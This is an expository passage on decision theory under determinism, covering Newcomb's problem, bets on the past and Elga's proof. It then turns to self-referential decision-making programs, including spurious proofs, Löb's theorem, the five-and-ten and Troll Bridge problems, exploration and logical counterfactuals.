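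In *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, Beebee agrees with Lewis that acting freely in a deterministic world doesn't require an ability to perform miracles. But she thinks Lewis's view of laws doesn't let him rule out that people have this ability. For Lewis, the laws are the regularities in the best summary of everything that actually happens, meaning the one that best combines simplicity with informativeness. A summary doesn't obviously limit what anyone is able to do. Beebee would solve the problem with a broadly conditional account of abilities, which incompatibilists tend to reject.

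Lewis returned to the subject in an outline found among his papers after his death in 2001. In *Nihil Obstat*, Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle explain that he proposed that someone is able to do something if and only if there is no obstacle to her doing it, where an obstacle is something that robustly prevents her from doing it. This account is also compatibilist.

Lewis's reply shows that the consequence argument needs a stronger premise than it first seems to, but not that the judge could have raised his hand. An incompatibilist who uses "could" in the physical sense will say that the judge could not perform an act that requires a miracle, even if he doesn't cause the miracle.

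### Newcomb's problem

Lewis's small miracles also matter for decision theory, because many causal decision theorists rely on them. Discussions of the dispute between causal and evidential decision theorists usually start with a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent one contains $1,000, and an opaque one contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take just the opaque box or both. Yesterday, a predictor who is right 99% of the time predicted the agent's choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that the agent would take both.

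| | The million is there | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

For an evidential decision theorist, taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that it contains the million. If dollars measure utility, taking one box has a value of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. Taking both has a value of 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. So the agent should take one box. The same holds for any predictor that is more than 50.05% accurate.

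A causal decision theorist weights each outcome by the agent's credence that the corresponding state would obtain if the agent took the action. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and nothing the agent does now can change that. If the agent's credence that the million is there is m, taking one box has a value of 1,000,000m and taking both has a value of 1,000,000m + 1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever m is.

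Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, uses watches to illustrate the difference between what an act is evidence for and what it causes. Owning a Rolex is good evidence that you are rich, because mostly rich people buy them, but buying one makes you poorer. Someone deciding whether to buy one should consider how the purchase would affect her bank balance, and causal decision theorists think the agent in Newcomb's problem should likewise consider what her choice would cause. People who take one box usually leave richer than people who take both, but causal decision theorists reply that each of them would have been richer still if she had taken both.

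Causal decision theorists have to be careful about which counterfactuals they use. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, describes a woman standing on a building with no safety net below. A friend says that if she jumped, she would die. She replies that she has no death wish, so if she jumped, there would be a net. Both remarks sound true. The friend holds fixed the absence of a net, while she holds fixed her wish to live and infers that things must have been different earlier, which philosophers call backtracking. In Newcomb's problem, "If I took only one box, the million would be there" also backtracks, and causal decision theorists set it aside because it isn't about what taking one box would cause.

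### Betting on the past

The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised a case in which holding the past fixed looks much worse. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Billie offers Suzie two bets on a proposition P and insists that she take one.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that Suzie now makes the hand movement that signals Bet 2. Suzie is certain that determinism is true, and she thinks she is free to take either bet.

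She cannot affect what the world was like 10 million years before Christ, so a causal decision theorist gives P the same credence p whichever bet she is evaluating. The expected value of Bet 1 is then 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1, and that of Bet 2 is p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10. Bet 1 is better by $9 whatever p is, because it wins $10 rather than $1 if P is true and loses $1 rather than $10 if P is false.

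But if Suzie takes Bet 1, the past didn't determine her to take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, determinism guarantees that P is true and she wins $1. She knows all this before she chooses. A bookmaker who found someone willing to take Bet 1 could offer it repeatedly and win every time.

Ahmed strengthens the point by redescribing the bets. On Lewis's account, Suzie could win $10 by taking Bet 1 only if a small miracle interrupted the events leading her to Bet 2. So Bet 1 amounts to a 10-to-1 bet that the laws of nature will fail in the next few minutes, and she is certain that they won't.

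One might object that Suzie should cross out two of the four boxes in the table because they are impossible, then compare losing $1 with winning $1 and take Bet 2. Ahmed agrees that this is sensible, but says that a causal decision theorist isn't entitled to reason this way. Before she decides, Suzie has some credence that P is true. Since P is about the distant past, she must keep that credence when she supposes that she takes Bet 1, and this gives the $10 some weight.

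Another way to avoid the problem is to say that Suzie does affect the past. On one theory of causation, A causes B if the two would stay correlated even when a free agent controlled A directly. Suzie's choice would then be a cause of the state of the world in 10 million BC. If determinism is true, the same would hold for everything anyone does, and Ahmed doubts that a theory with this implication is about causation at all.

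Bet 1 has the same structure as taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. Many people would take both boxes, but Ahmed reports that everyone he asked, in seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2. The causal decision theorists among them insisted that their theory didn't recommend Bet 1. Newcomb's problem also requires an extraordinary predictor, whereas Suzie only has to believe in determinism and her own freedom, as many sane people do.

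### Elga's proof

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that a causal decision theorist cannot fix the problem to her full satisfaction by adjusting how she handles the past. He uses two cases with the same agent, who either raises its hand or keeps it down. D is the proposition that a certain set of deterministic regularities are exceptionless laws of nature, and the agent thinks D is more likely true than false.

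In the first case, the agent cares only about giving the right answer. Raising its hand affirms D and keeping it down denies D. It seems obvious that the agent should affirm D. In the second case, H is the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900 was such that, if D is true, the agent raises its hand now. The agent gets a large benefit M if H is true, and a small benefit T if it keeps its hand down. This is Newcomb's problem with the state of the world in 1900 in place of the predictor, so a causal decision theorist should keep her hand down.

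Lewis's account of small miracles gives the wrong answer in the first case. Suppose D is true and the agent affirms it. On Lewis's account, if the agent had denied D instead, a miracle would have occurred, D would have been false, and the denial would have been correct. So affirming D would have no advantage over denying it, even for an agent that is almost certain of D.

Elga's proof applies to every theory that evaluates an action by supposing that the agent performs it and then averaging utilities, weighted by the resulting probabilities. This includes evidential decision theory and most versions of causal decision theory. Let P↑ be the agent's probabilities on the supposition that it raises its hand, and P↓ those on the supposition that it keeps its hand down.

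1. To recommend affirming D in the first case, a theory needs P↑(D) > P↓(not D), since each answer scores 1 if it is right.
2. To recommend keeping the hand down in the second case, however large M is compared with T, it needs P↓(H) ≥ P↑(H).
3. If D is true and the hand goes up, H must be true. So P↑(H) ≥ P↑(D).
4. If H is true and the hand stays down, D must be false. So P↓(not D) ≥ P↓(H).

The last three lines give P↓(not D) ≥ P↓(H) ≥ P↑(H) ≥ P↑(D), which contradicts the first line. A causal decision theorist must therefore either give up her answer to one of the two cases or abandon this whole family of theories. Elga, himself a causal decision theorist, says he would rather not have to choose.

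### What to hold fixed

Schwarz (2014), in *Decision-making under determinism*, traces the problem to the fact that things outside an agent's causal control can logically imply something within it. Suzie controls neither the past nor the laws, but under determinism they jointly settle which bet she takes, which she does control. So she can't hold fixed everything she doesn't control and still ask what would happen if she took the other bet.

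Van Inwagen would say that she doesn't control which bet she takes either, because if something isn't up to her, neither are its consequences. Compatibilists deny this. But a compatibilist who evaluates actions by counterfactuals has to say whether the past or the laws would have been different if the agent had acted differently, and the bets make both answers look bad.

According to Cian Dorr, if the judge had raised his hand, the laws would still have held and the microscopic details of the world would have differed all the way back, though the history that people notice would have been much the same. In *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, McNamara discusses an example of Dorr's that makes this view attractive. Frank has spent his career defending a deterministic law, which is in fact true, and he is now debating someone who thinks it has exceptions. On Lewis's view, if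 someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, a small miracle would have occurred and Frank's whole career would have been a mistake, which seems absurd.

Schwarz notes in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* that a decision theory that uses Dorr's counterfactuals gives the answers Ahmed wants. But in Elga's second case, it recommends raising the hand, which goes against the usual causal reasoning. Elga thinks one might tolerate this because hardly anyone cares about the microscopic state of the world in 1900.

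Gallow describes a choice between two bets that makes this drawback harder to accept. Suppose you are certain that the universe began in state c. Bet A pays $10 if it did and nothing if it didn't, and bet B pays $1 if it did and $11 if it didn't. A is clearly the better bet. But on Dorr's view, if you take A, then had you taken B, the universe would have begun differently and you would have won $11. If you take B, you win $1, and had you taken A, you would have won nothing. So by these counterfactuals, B does better than A whichever you take. Lewis's view gives the same bad result if "the universe began in state c" is replaced with "there is no miracle".

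### Ignoring what would take a miracle

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, keep Lewis's counterfactuals but deny that all of them matter to a decision. In their example, Simone has a credence of 0.99 in a proposition H about the past. She is offered a bet that wins her a car worth $10,000 if H is true and loses her $10 if H is false. But she knows that H, together with the laws, determines that she won't accept. Under standard causal decision theory, the expected value of accepting is 0.99 × 10,000 − 0.01 × 10, or about $9,900. Yet if she accepts, H must be false and she loses $10.

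Sandgren and Williamson grant that if H is true, Simone would win the car if she accepted. They call this counterfactual irrelevant, because she could win only through a breach of the laws, and it would be wishful thinking to act in the hope of one. In their theory, the agent first sets aside, for each action, every state in which it knows that taking the action would break a law. It then scales up its credences in the remaining states so that they add up to 1, and calculates expected utility as usual. Simone therefore compares a certain loss of $10 with losing nothing. Suzie compares losing $1 with winning $1, and takes Bet 2.

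In most decisions, the first step removes no actions. The umbrella agent may be sure that one of its two actions would require a miracle, but it doesn't know which until it has decided. An agent that could read its own source code might know sooner. The agent also still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor.

The theory gives up the principle that an agent should never take an option that does worse in every state, because it recommends Bet 2, which does worse in both. It also has to specify how sure an agent must be that an outcome would break a law before ignoring that outcome. Sandgren and Williamson begin by assuming certainty and knowledge, then consider relaxing this assumption. As Elga points out, they don't intend the theory to handle bets on the laws by itself. For those bets, *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* suggests two other repairs, one of which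 lets counterfactuals range over impossible worlds. An agent could then suppose that it acts differently while its past and the laws stay the same, but it would be supposing a contradiction.

Kment (2023), in *Decision, causality, and predetermination*, starts from a similar thought but changes the rule for every decision. Under the new rule, an agent should evaluate each option assuming that it is compatible with all the facts that the agent's decision doesn't affect. If Suzie assumes this about Bet 1, she is assuming that the past and the laws didn't determine her to take Bet 2, and she expects to lose $1. If she assumes it about Bet 2, she expects to win $1.

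### Laws as predictors

Fusco accepts Elga's two recommendations but challenges the way he combines them. She treats the laws as an extremely accurate predictor. Given a full description of the early universe, they yield a prediction of whether the agent will raise its hand. The agent trusts this prediction whatever it does, much as it might trust an old roommate who always guesses its choices. So the more confident the agent becomes that it will raise its hand, the more confident it becomes that the laws predicted this.

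Elga assumes that the agent brings the same probabilities to both cases. Fusco replies that deliberation can change them. An agent settling on affirming D has grown more confident that its hand will go up, while an agent settling on the small benefit T has grown more confident that its hand will stay down. Their credences about 1900 then differ, and the inequalities in Elga's proof no longer have to hold between a single pair of suppositions. Decision theorists use the term "decision dependence" for the idea that what an agent should do can depend on what it currently expects to do.

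This requires the agent to have credences about its own action while it is still deciding, and some philosophers think that is impossible. It also doesn't help anyone who dislikes causal decision theory's advice about Suzie's bets. Bet 1's expected payoff is $9 higher than Bet 2's at every credence in P, so no change in her credences during deliberation could make a causal decision theorist prefer Bet 2.

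### Keeping both the past and the laws

Gallow sets out the underlying puzzle as four claims. Suppose the laws are deterministic and you take option a.

1. If you hadn't taken a, there would have been no miracle.
2. If you hadn't taken a, the universe would have begun in the same way.
3. If you hadn't taken a, something or other would have been different.
4. If two things would have been the case and together they necessitate a third, the third would have been the case too.

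These claims are each plausible, but they can't all be true. The beginning of the universe and the absence of miracles together necessitate everything that actually happened, so by the fourth claim nothing would have been different. Lewis denies the first claim and Dorr the second. Denying the third would make every option equally good in every decision, since nothing would depend on what anyone did. Gallow thinks denying it would also ruin many scientific explanations, which rely on how some events depend on others, whether or not anyone is free.

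That leaves the fourth claim. Gallow offers an account of counterfactuals on which the first two claims are both true, as they seem to be when we hold fixed whatever our choices don't cause. On this account, a causal decision theorist can recommend the sensible bets on both the laws and how the universe began.

The drawback of Gallow's account is that an agent can no longer freely combine what it knows about an action it won't take. The umbrella agent knows that if it had left its umbrella, the universe would have begun in the same way and no law would have failed, but it must not infer from these together that it would have taken the umbrella. Ordinary probabilities allow such inferences, because if two claims each have a probability of 1, so does everything they jointly entail. So Gallow avoids Elga's proof by giving up one of its assumptions about what it is to suppose something.

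McNamara, in a forthcoming paper, thinks that what an agent should hold fixed in a counterfactual depends on which question the decision raises. In a bet on the laws, the question is what the laws are, so the agent holds them fixed and bets on them. In Newcomb's problem, the question is how much money the opaque box contains, so the agent holds that amount fixed and takes both boxes. A case like Suzie's raises one question about the past and another about the laws, and no supposition about the other bet can hold both fixed. McNamara therefore lets the agent consider every way of filling in the counterfactual, and in this case his theory recommends Bet 2, as evidential decision theory does.

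Elga had briefly considered such an approach and asked for a general rule about what to hold fixed in which situations. McNamara provides much of that rule. He requires, for example, that each possible answer to the question be compatible with every option, and that the agent's choice not influence which answer is true. But his verdicts still depend on judgements about which questions are salient in a situation, and a critic may suspect that these judgements follow the intuitions about the bets instead of explaining them.

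### What the bets count against

One could also conclude that Suzie isn't making a decision. According to Elga, the philosopher James Joyce argues that no set of states properly represents the bet on the past, because the states in a genuine decision must be independent of the agent's options. Joyce's objection is to particular decision problems, and McNamara reports that Joyce doesn't think certainty about determinism prevents people from seeing themselves as free. An incompatibilist could go further and say that determinism leaves Suzie nothing to decide, so bad advice to her shouldn't count against a decision theory.

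Ahmed answers that the difficulty arises even without determinism. Suppose the laws are only probabilistic, and someone must choose between two bets on Q, a proposition about the distant past. The first bet wins $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if it is false. The second wins $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if it is false. Q is true in 20% of cases where someone takes the first bet and 80% of cases where someone takes the second. The first bet's result is $2 better whether or not Q is true, but people who take it lose 20 cents on average, while people who take the second win 20 cents. Someone who says that Suzie has no choice would therefore have to say the same of many agents whose actions are not determined. Ahmed adds that decision theory should apply to the decisions people actually face, whether or not those are free in the incompatibilist's sense.

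Almost everyone prefers Bet 2, which also suggests that the fault lies in how causal decision theorists evaluate the bets. If determinism made evaluation pointless, nobody should find one of Suzie's bets obviously better. Evidential decision theory has no difficulty recommending Bet 2, and Sandgren and Williamson, Kment, and McNamara each recommend it too.

The disagreements about miracles do not affect the umbrella agent, whose utilities depend only on rain and on whether it is carrying anything. Whether it would have left the umbrella because a neuron fired differently or because particles were arranged slightly differently long ago, the chance of rain would still have been 0.5 and the expected utility of leaving the umbrella would still have been 5. The accounts give different expected utilities only when an agent's payoff depends on the facts that determine its action, which almost never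 happens outside philosophy.

The bets do raise a problem for List's picture of choice as a fork, with one past behind the agent and several futures ahead. Ahmed ends the chapter on deterministic cases in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* with a discussion of the openness of the past, where he thinks a deliberating agent should see itself as choosing between roads that were separate all along. If Suzie takes Bet 2, she is on a road where P was always true, and if she takes Bet 1, she is on one where P was always false. This makes sense of why she should take Bet 2, but an incompatibilist will say that someone who has been on one road since before she was born has never had a choice between the two.

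## Programs that reason about what they would do

The umbrella program can look up what would happen if it left its umbrella behind because somebody typed the results into a table in its memory. The table contains nothing about the program's own code, so the program can use it without predicting whether it will leave the umbrella.

A program that can read its own source code is in a harder position than Suzie, whose taking the other bet would have required a different past or different laws. What a program returns for a given input is a mathematical fact, like the sum of two numbers, so a different answer from the same code and input would require different arithmetic. Programmers can still write such a program to compare several actions and pick the best, but it can go wrong in instructive ways.

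### An agent that looks for proofs

Vladimir Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, imagines a deterministic program called agent() inside a larger deterministic program called world(). The larger program runs agent() to get its action, then returns the agent's utility as a number. The agent can read the source code of both programs, so it isn't missing any information and doesn't have to account for chance. It must make world() return the highest number possible, and it has to work for many different worlds.

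One of these worlds is Newcomb's problem, with the same sums in the boxes as before. Returning 1 means taking only the opaque box, and returning 2 means taking both. The world program runs agent() once to predict the choice and fill the opaque box, then runs it again to determine the payout. The same code gives the same answer both times, so this predictor is never wrong.

The agent follows three steps:

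1. It goes through all formal proofs up to some maximum length and keeps the conclusions of the form "agent() = A implies world() = U".
2. Among these, it finds the one with the largest U.
3. It returns the A from that conclusion.

The agent never runs world(), because world() would run agent() again and the loop would never end. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can easily find two proofs by reading the code of world(). One shows that agent() = 1 implies world() = 1,000,000, and the other shows that agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000. So the agent returns 1 and gets the million.

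A reader of Slepnev's post suggested a simpler method. The agent could replace every call to agent() with a fixed number, run the resulting program for each number, and return the number that gave the best result. This works if the agent can find every place where the world depends on it. But the predictor might use a differently written program that always gives the same answer as agent(). An agent that looks for proofs can discover that the two programs give the same answer and take this into account.

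### Why the false premises do no harm

In formal logic, "P implies Q" is true whenever P is false, whatever Q is. Since the agent returns 1, it is true that agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000, and also that agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000,000,000. If the agent found a proof of the second implication, it would take both boxes to get the billion.

Slepnev argues that this can't happen. Suppose the agent did find such a proof. It would return 2, and world() would return 1,000, so the implication would have a true first half and a false second half. Anyone could run the programs and turn the record of the run into a formal proof of this, so the proof system would be inconsistent. If the system is consistent, then, the implication the agent acts on must be true, because acting on it makes its first half true.

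This also explains why the agent can't prove that it won't return 2. If it did, it could add a line or two and prove that returning 2 yields a billion, since anything follows from a contradiction. It would then return 2, and the system would have proved something false. So a consistent system contains no such proof, except perhaps one so close to the maximum length that the extra lines don't fit. An observer can prove that the agent returns 1 by following its run step by step, but this proof has to describe the entire search and is far too long for the search to include.

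One commenter wondered why the agent can't conclude that it will return 1 once it has proved a payoff for each action and found that returning 1 has the higher one. That conclusion follows only if no other proof gives an even higher payoff for returning 2, and to rule that out the agent would have to prove that its proof system is consistent. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

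Slepnev offers this as a workable notion of "could", and agrees that one can see it as a formal version of Yudkowsky's account. Like McCarthy's greedy John, this agent can compare its actions without forgetting anything about itself, in its case because it cannot obtain the knowledge that would cause trouble.

But the argument guarantees very little about the actions the agent rejects. Suppose the search finds that returning 1 implies a utility of 5 and returning 2 implies a utility of 1,000. The agent will return 2 and get 1,000. As another commenter pointed out, the argument doesn't show that the agent would have got 5 by returning 1. The implication about returning 1 is true simply because the agent doesn't return 1, and it would be just as true with any other number in place of 5. If returning 1 would actually have yielded 2,000, the agent has made a mistake that its reasoning doesn't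 reveal.

### The five-and-ten problem

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows how this can happen even in a very easy decision. An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 note or a $10 note. It knows its own code and the code of its world. It searches for a proof that taking the 5 leads to more money than taking the 10. If it finds one, it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10. If it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the 5, although one would expect it to find none.

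The explanation depends on a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. It says that whenever a proof system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for a sentence S, the system can also prove S itself. Surprisingly, then, a system can prove that its proofs of a sentence would be correct only if it can prove that sentence anyway. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that Gödel's result is a special case. When S is a contradiction, the theorem implies that a system that proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction.

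Now let S be the sentence "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0". The argument runs:

1. Suppose S is provable. Then the agent finds the proof and takes the 5.
2. It gets 5, so the first half of S is true.
3. It doesn't take the 10, so the second half of S is true as well, because its premise is false.
4. So if S is provable, S is true. The proof system can establish this by following the agent's code.
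5. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.
6. So the agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

Every step of the proof is valid, but S is true only because the agent acts on it. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More thinking time doesn't help, since the agent needs only enough time to find the proof. It also never takes the 10, so it never sees what would happen if it did.

Taking the 10 is clearly an option for this agent by McCarthy's test with the cut wires, because the agent gets $10 if we replace its output with "take the 10". The agent compares its two options, as a good decision-maker should, but its estimate for one of them is worthless. So an agent can have several options by an outsider's standard and still never evaluate one of them properly.

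Slepnev's 2010 agent escapes this trap because it collects all the proofs within its limit before acting, and there is a very short proof that taking the 10 yields 10. The trap catches agents that act as soon as they have a suitable proof, and looking at short proofs first doesn't reliably protect them. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev 2012) describes an agent that takes a proof from another program, checks that it is valid, and acts on it. The other program looks only for a proof that the 5 is best, and by Löb's theorem it finds one. If a long, pointless calculation is added to the part of world() that pays out the 10, a genuine proof about the 10 becomes much longer because it has to follow the calculation, while the spurious proof can ignore it and stays about the same length.

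Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the problem either. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses a version of Löb's theorem for proof searches with a length limit, and self-fulfilling proofs still occur once the limit is high enough.

These proofs can also be useful. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. FairBot is a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's. If "both cooperate" is provable, both programs find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable. The reasoning is as circular as in the five-and-ten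 problem, but here it leads to a good outcome for both players.

### Doing what one has proved one won't do

Vladimir Nesov suggested a repair. The agent first checks, for each action, whether it can prove that it won't take that action. If it finds such a proof, it immediately takes the action. People call this "playing chicken with the universe".

The rule is meant never to be used, and it never will be if the agent's proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. If the system proved that the agent wouldn't take the 10, the agent would take it, and the system would have proved something false. This blocks the spurious argument about the two notes. If S were provable, the system could combine it with the provable fact that taking the 10 yields 10, and so prove that the agent doesn't take the 10. The agent would then take it, and S would be false. So the fourth step, from "S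 is provable" to "S is true", no longer works.

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows that in one simple model, an agent is guaranteed to choose the best action only if it has a rule to take any action it can prove it won't take. The agent has an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given sentence has a proof of any length. For each action, the agent goes through the possible results in a fixed order and stops at the first one it can prove the action implies. It then takes the action with the best result.

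The agent's choice depends on the order in which it checks possible results. If it first checks whether the 5 yields 5 and whether the 10 yields 0, it takes the 5, by Benson-Tilsen's theorem. If it first checks the highest possible result for both actions, it takes the 10. This has the same effect as Nesov's rule, because an agent that proved it wouldn't take an action would immediately assign that action the best possible result. Benson-Tilsen proves that only this order guarantees the agent the best available result whatever the payoffs are.

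He isn't happy with the repair, though, because the agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge and might not keep the rule if it could edit its own code. The rule also works less well for agents that use probabilities.

Demski describes a worse problem in *Troll Bridge* and credits it to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or stay where it is, which is worth 0. But if the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll will blow up the bridge, and crossing is then worth −10. In this version, a bad reason means that the agent's proof system is inconsistent. The agent takes the action with the best provable result, and its design already protects it against spurious proofs about the two notes.

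Suppose the agent crosses even though it can prove that crossing yields −10. It would do this only if it could also prove that crossing yields something better. Its proof system would then be inconsistent, so the troll would blow up the bridge and the agent would get −10. So if "crossing yields −10" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable, and the agent does not cross.

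Demski accepts the agent's decision not to cross, since an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that its system is consistent, and so can't prove that the bridge is safe. He objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode if it crossed, as if walking across a bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent. One commenter found this reasoning perfectly sane, because the agent would cross only if it had proved its own consistency, and only an inconsistent system can prove that. Demski replied that a chess player has to work out what a move would lead to before she can call it insane. If she assumes from the start that she would have to be mad to play it, and would therefore play the rest of the game badly, she may reject a good move only because she was going to reject it anyway.

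### Credences in place of proofs

These difficulties also arise, in a slightly different form, for an expected utility maximiser, even though it normally works with credences rather than insisting on proofs.

Evidential decision theory relies on credences conditional on each action, which are usually defined as

P(outcome | action) = P(outcome and action) / P(action)

In standard Bayesian theory, an agent assigns credence 1 to every logical truth. If it knows its own code and everything else that affects its decision, it assigns credence 1 to the action it will take and credence 0 to every other action. The expected utility formula then divides by zero for the other actions, so their expected utilities are undefined and the agent cannot compare them with that of the action it will take.

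A natural response is that no real agent is certain what it will do, since a stray particle might always flip a bit in its hardware. This avoids dividing by zero, but Demski and Garrabrant show that it may produce silly answers. Consider a robot that almost always takes the left path and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. If it goes right, it is probably broken and can expect trouble. So it goes left, even if the right path is much better.

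Slepnev's readers found another problem, this time for agents that assign credences to implications. Suppose world() returns 1,000 if the agent returns 1 and 5 if it returns 2. Because part of the agent is badly designed, it is almost certain that returning 1 implies a utility of 1 and that returning 2 implies a utility of 5. It therefore returns 2 and gets 5. Both implications are now true, the first because the agent didn't return 1 and the second because it got 5. If we graded the agent's credences by its confidence in false sentences, it would get almost full marks, even though it missed out on 995. An agent therefore needs accurate estimates of what each action would lead to, which true implications don't provide when their first half is false.

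The counterpart of Nesov's rule here is to take any action that has a credence of 0. The agent can then never be certain that it won't take an action, so it can always do the division. But Eisenstat's troll can blow up the bridge if the agent crosses because of this rule. The agent then becomes certain, by much the same argument, that crossing yields −10.

This version is harder to excuse than the original, because an agent with credences is supposed to weigh risks. If it thinks its logic is very probably sound, it should think the bridge is very probably safe and cross. Demski points out that the agent refuses even if the explosion would lower its utility by only 0.000001 and a safe crossing would still be worth 10. It has concluded that the explosion is certain if it crosses, so it gives the possible gain no weight.

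### Occasional exploration

Another approach is to have the agent ignore its calculations and act at random with some small probability, conventionally called epsilon. An agent that keeps facing the same two notes will then occasionally take the $10 note, find that it gets $10, and correct its estimate.

Demski sees this as a close relative of Nesov's rule. An agent might take an action if it has proved that it won't, if its credence in taking it is 0, or if that credence is below epsilon. Random exploration has nearly the same effect but uses an outside source of randomness. It works only if the agent can't tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise, the agent may treat those occasions as special and learn nothing from them about its ordinary decisions.

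Exploration can also mislead an agent. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard. The interviewer wants to hire somebody who wouldn't steal, and is an excellent judge of character or can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer might not predict a theft that results from a rare random impulse, so the applicant might profit from it. If she concluded that stealing is profitable and adopted it as a policy, the interviewer would predict this and reject her. An agent that acts at random learns what happens when it does something unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it does the same thing for its own reasons.

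Exploration does not get a logical agent past the troll either. If the troll also blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses at random, one kind of agent that learns about logic over time may cross safely for a long while, collecting 10 each time, before it finds the proof based on Löb's theorem and stops crossing. An agent that learns only from rewards, without logical reasoning, may do better. If it starts out optimistic enough about the bridge, it keeps crossing.

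*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) makes testing part of the definition of rationality. Its agent faces a long series of decisions and considers many hypotheses, each with a recommended action and a promised reward. If a hypothesis's promised reward keeps exceeding what the agent expects to get, the agent may go on rejecting that hypothesis only if it has tested the hypothesis repeatedly and the actual rewards have fallen well short.

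Oesterheld and colleagues describe an offer that no logically omniscient agent can handle. Option a₀ pays 0.5. Option a₁ pays 1 if the agent's program chooses a₀ on this very problem, and 0 otherwise. If the agent knows that it will choose a₀, then a₁ is worth 1, and it should choose a₁. If it knows that it will choose a₁, then a₁ is worth 0, and it should choose a₀. So an agent that always knows its choice and always takes the better option can't exist. Their agent learns to take a₀ nearly every time. Whenever it tests a₁, it gets 0, so any hypothesis that predicts more than 0.5 for a₁ turns out to be wrong.

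The theory doesn't define what an agent would have received from the options it didn't choose, so it avoids all the problems with false premises. However, one can state within it only that the agent has tested a₁ and done badly, not that the agent would have done badly by choosing a₁ this time. The theory also describes what agents learn in the long run, and doesn't cover how an agent should evaluate an action in a decision it will face only once.

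Agents that don't explore enough may never discover their mistakes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their own actions along with everything else in their world. Such an agent may have what the paper calls a dogmatic belief, for example that any departure from its usual behaviour will end in catastrophe. An agent that believed this about leaving its umbrella at home would carry it every day, and so would never see evidence against the belief.

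Meulemans and colleagues prove that, in their setting, this problem can arise in any world and for any deterministic policies, however foolish. There are always beliefs that make each agent's policy the best response and that nothing the agents observe will contradict. Curiosity helps a little, since an agent may try an action for the information it would gain, but it often isn't enough to overcome a belief that the action would be catastrophic. Researchers have designed bolder kinds of exploration for ordinary learning agents, but Meulemans and colleagues leave it to future work to adapt these to agents that predict themselves.

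### Supposing something impossible

All these repairs try either to keep an agent from finding out what it will do or to give it some experience of the alternatives. A more satisfying solution would specify what an agent should suppose when it asks what would happen if it did something else, even if it already knows it won't.

A program's output is a mathematical fact, so supposing that the program outputs something else means supposing something logically impossible. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible premise a counterpossible, and researchers on agents usually call it a logical counterfactual. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) point out that some of these conditionals seem sensible. For example, if P were equal to NP, roughly meaning that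 every problem whose solutions are easy to check was also easy to solve, much of the encryption on the internet would fail. This would still seem right if somebody proved that P is not equal to NP, although in formal logic anything follows from a false mathematical claim.

Soares and Fallenstein's main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that holds its twin's action fixed will defect, because it gains 1 by defecting whatever the twin does. But the twins are identical, so they can't act differently from each other. Soares and Fallenstein think the agent should ask what would happen if the algorithm it shares with its twin returned "cooperate", and conclude that both would get 2.

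One of two attempts to turn this into a general method uses a diagram of what depends on what, in which the algorithm has its own node and the actions of both twins depend on it. To evaluate "cooperate", the agent sets the node to that value and traces the effects. The diagram is easy to draw for exact copies. It is much less clear how the agent should recognise its own algorithm in a different programming language, or how the diagram should represent programs that predict the agent imperfectly or merely tend to behave as it does.

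The other attempt is an agent that searches for proofs, much like Slepnev's. It considers possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that it can prove leads to the outcome. This works when the agent evaluates its own actions, but not when it evaluates somebody else's. Suppose another program always returns Low, though High would earn it 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. It is trivial to prove that this program never returns Medium, so "if it returns Medium, it gets 3" is also provable. If the method considers Medium before High, it will therefore select Medium as the program's best action. This is a flaw because we should be able to use a theory of choice to work out what somebody else should have done.

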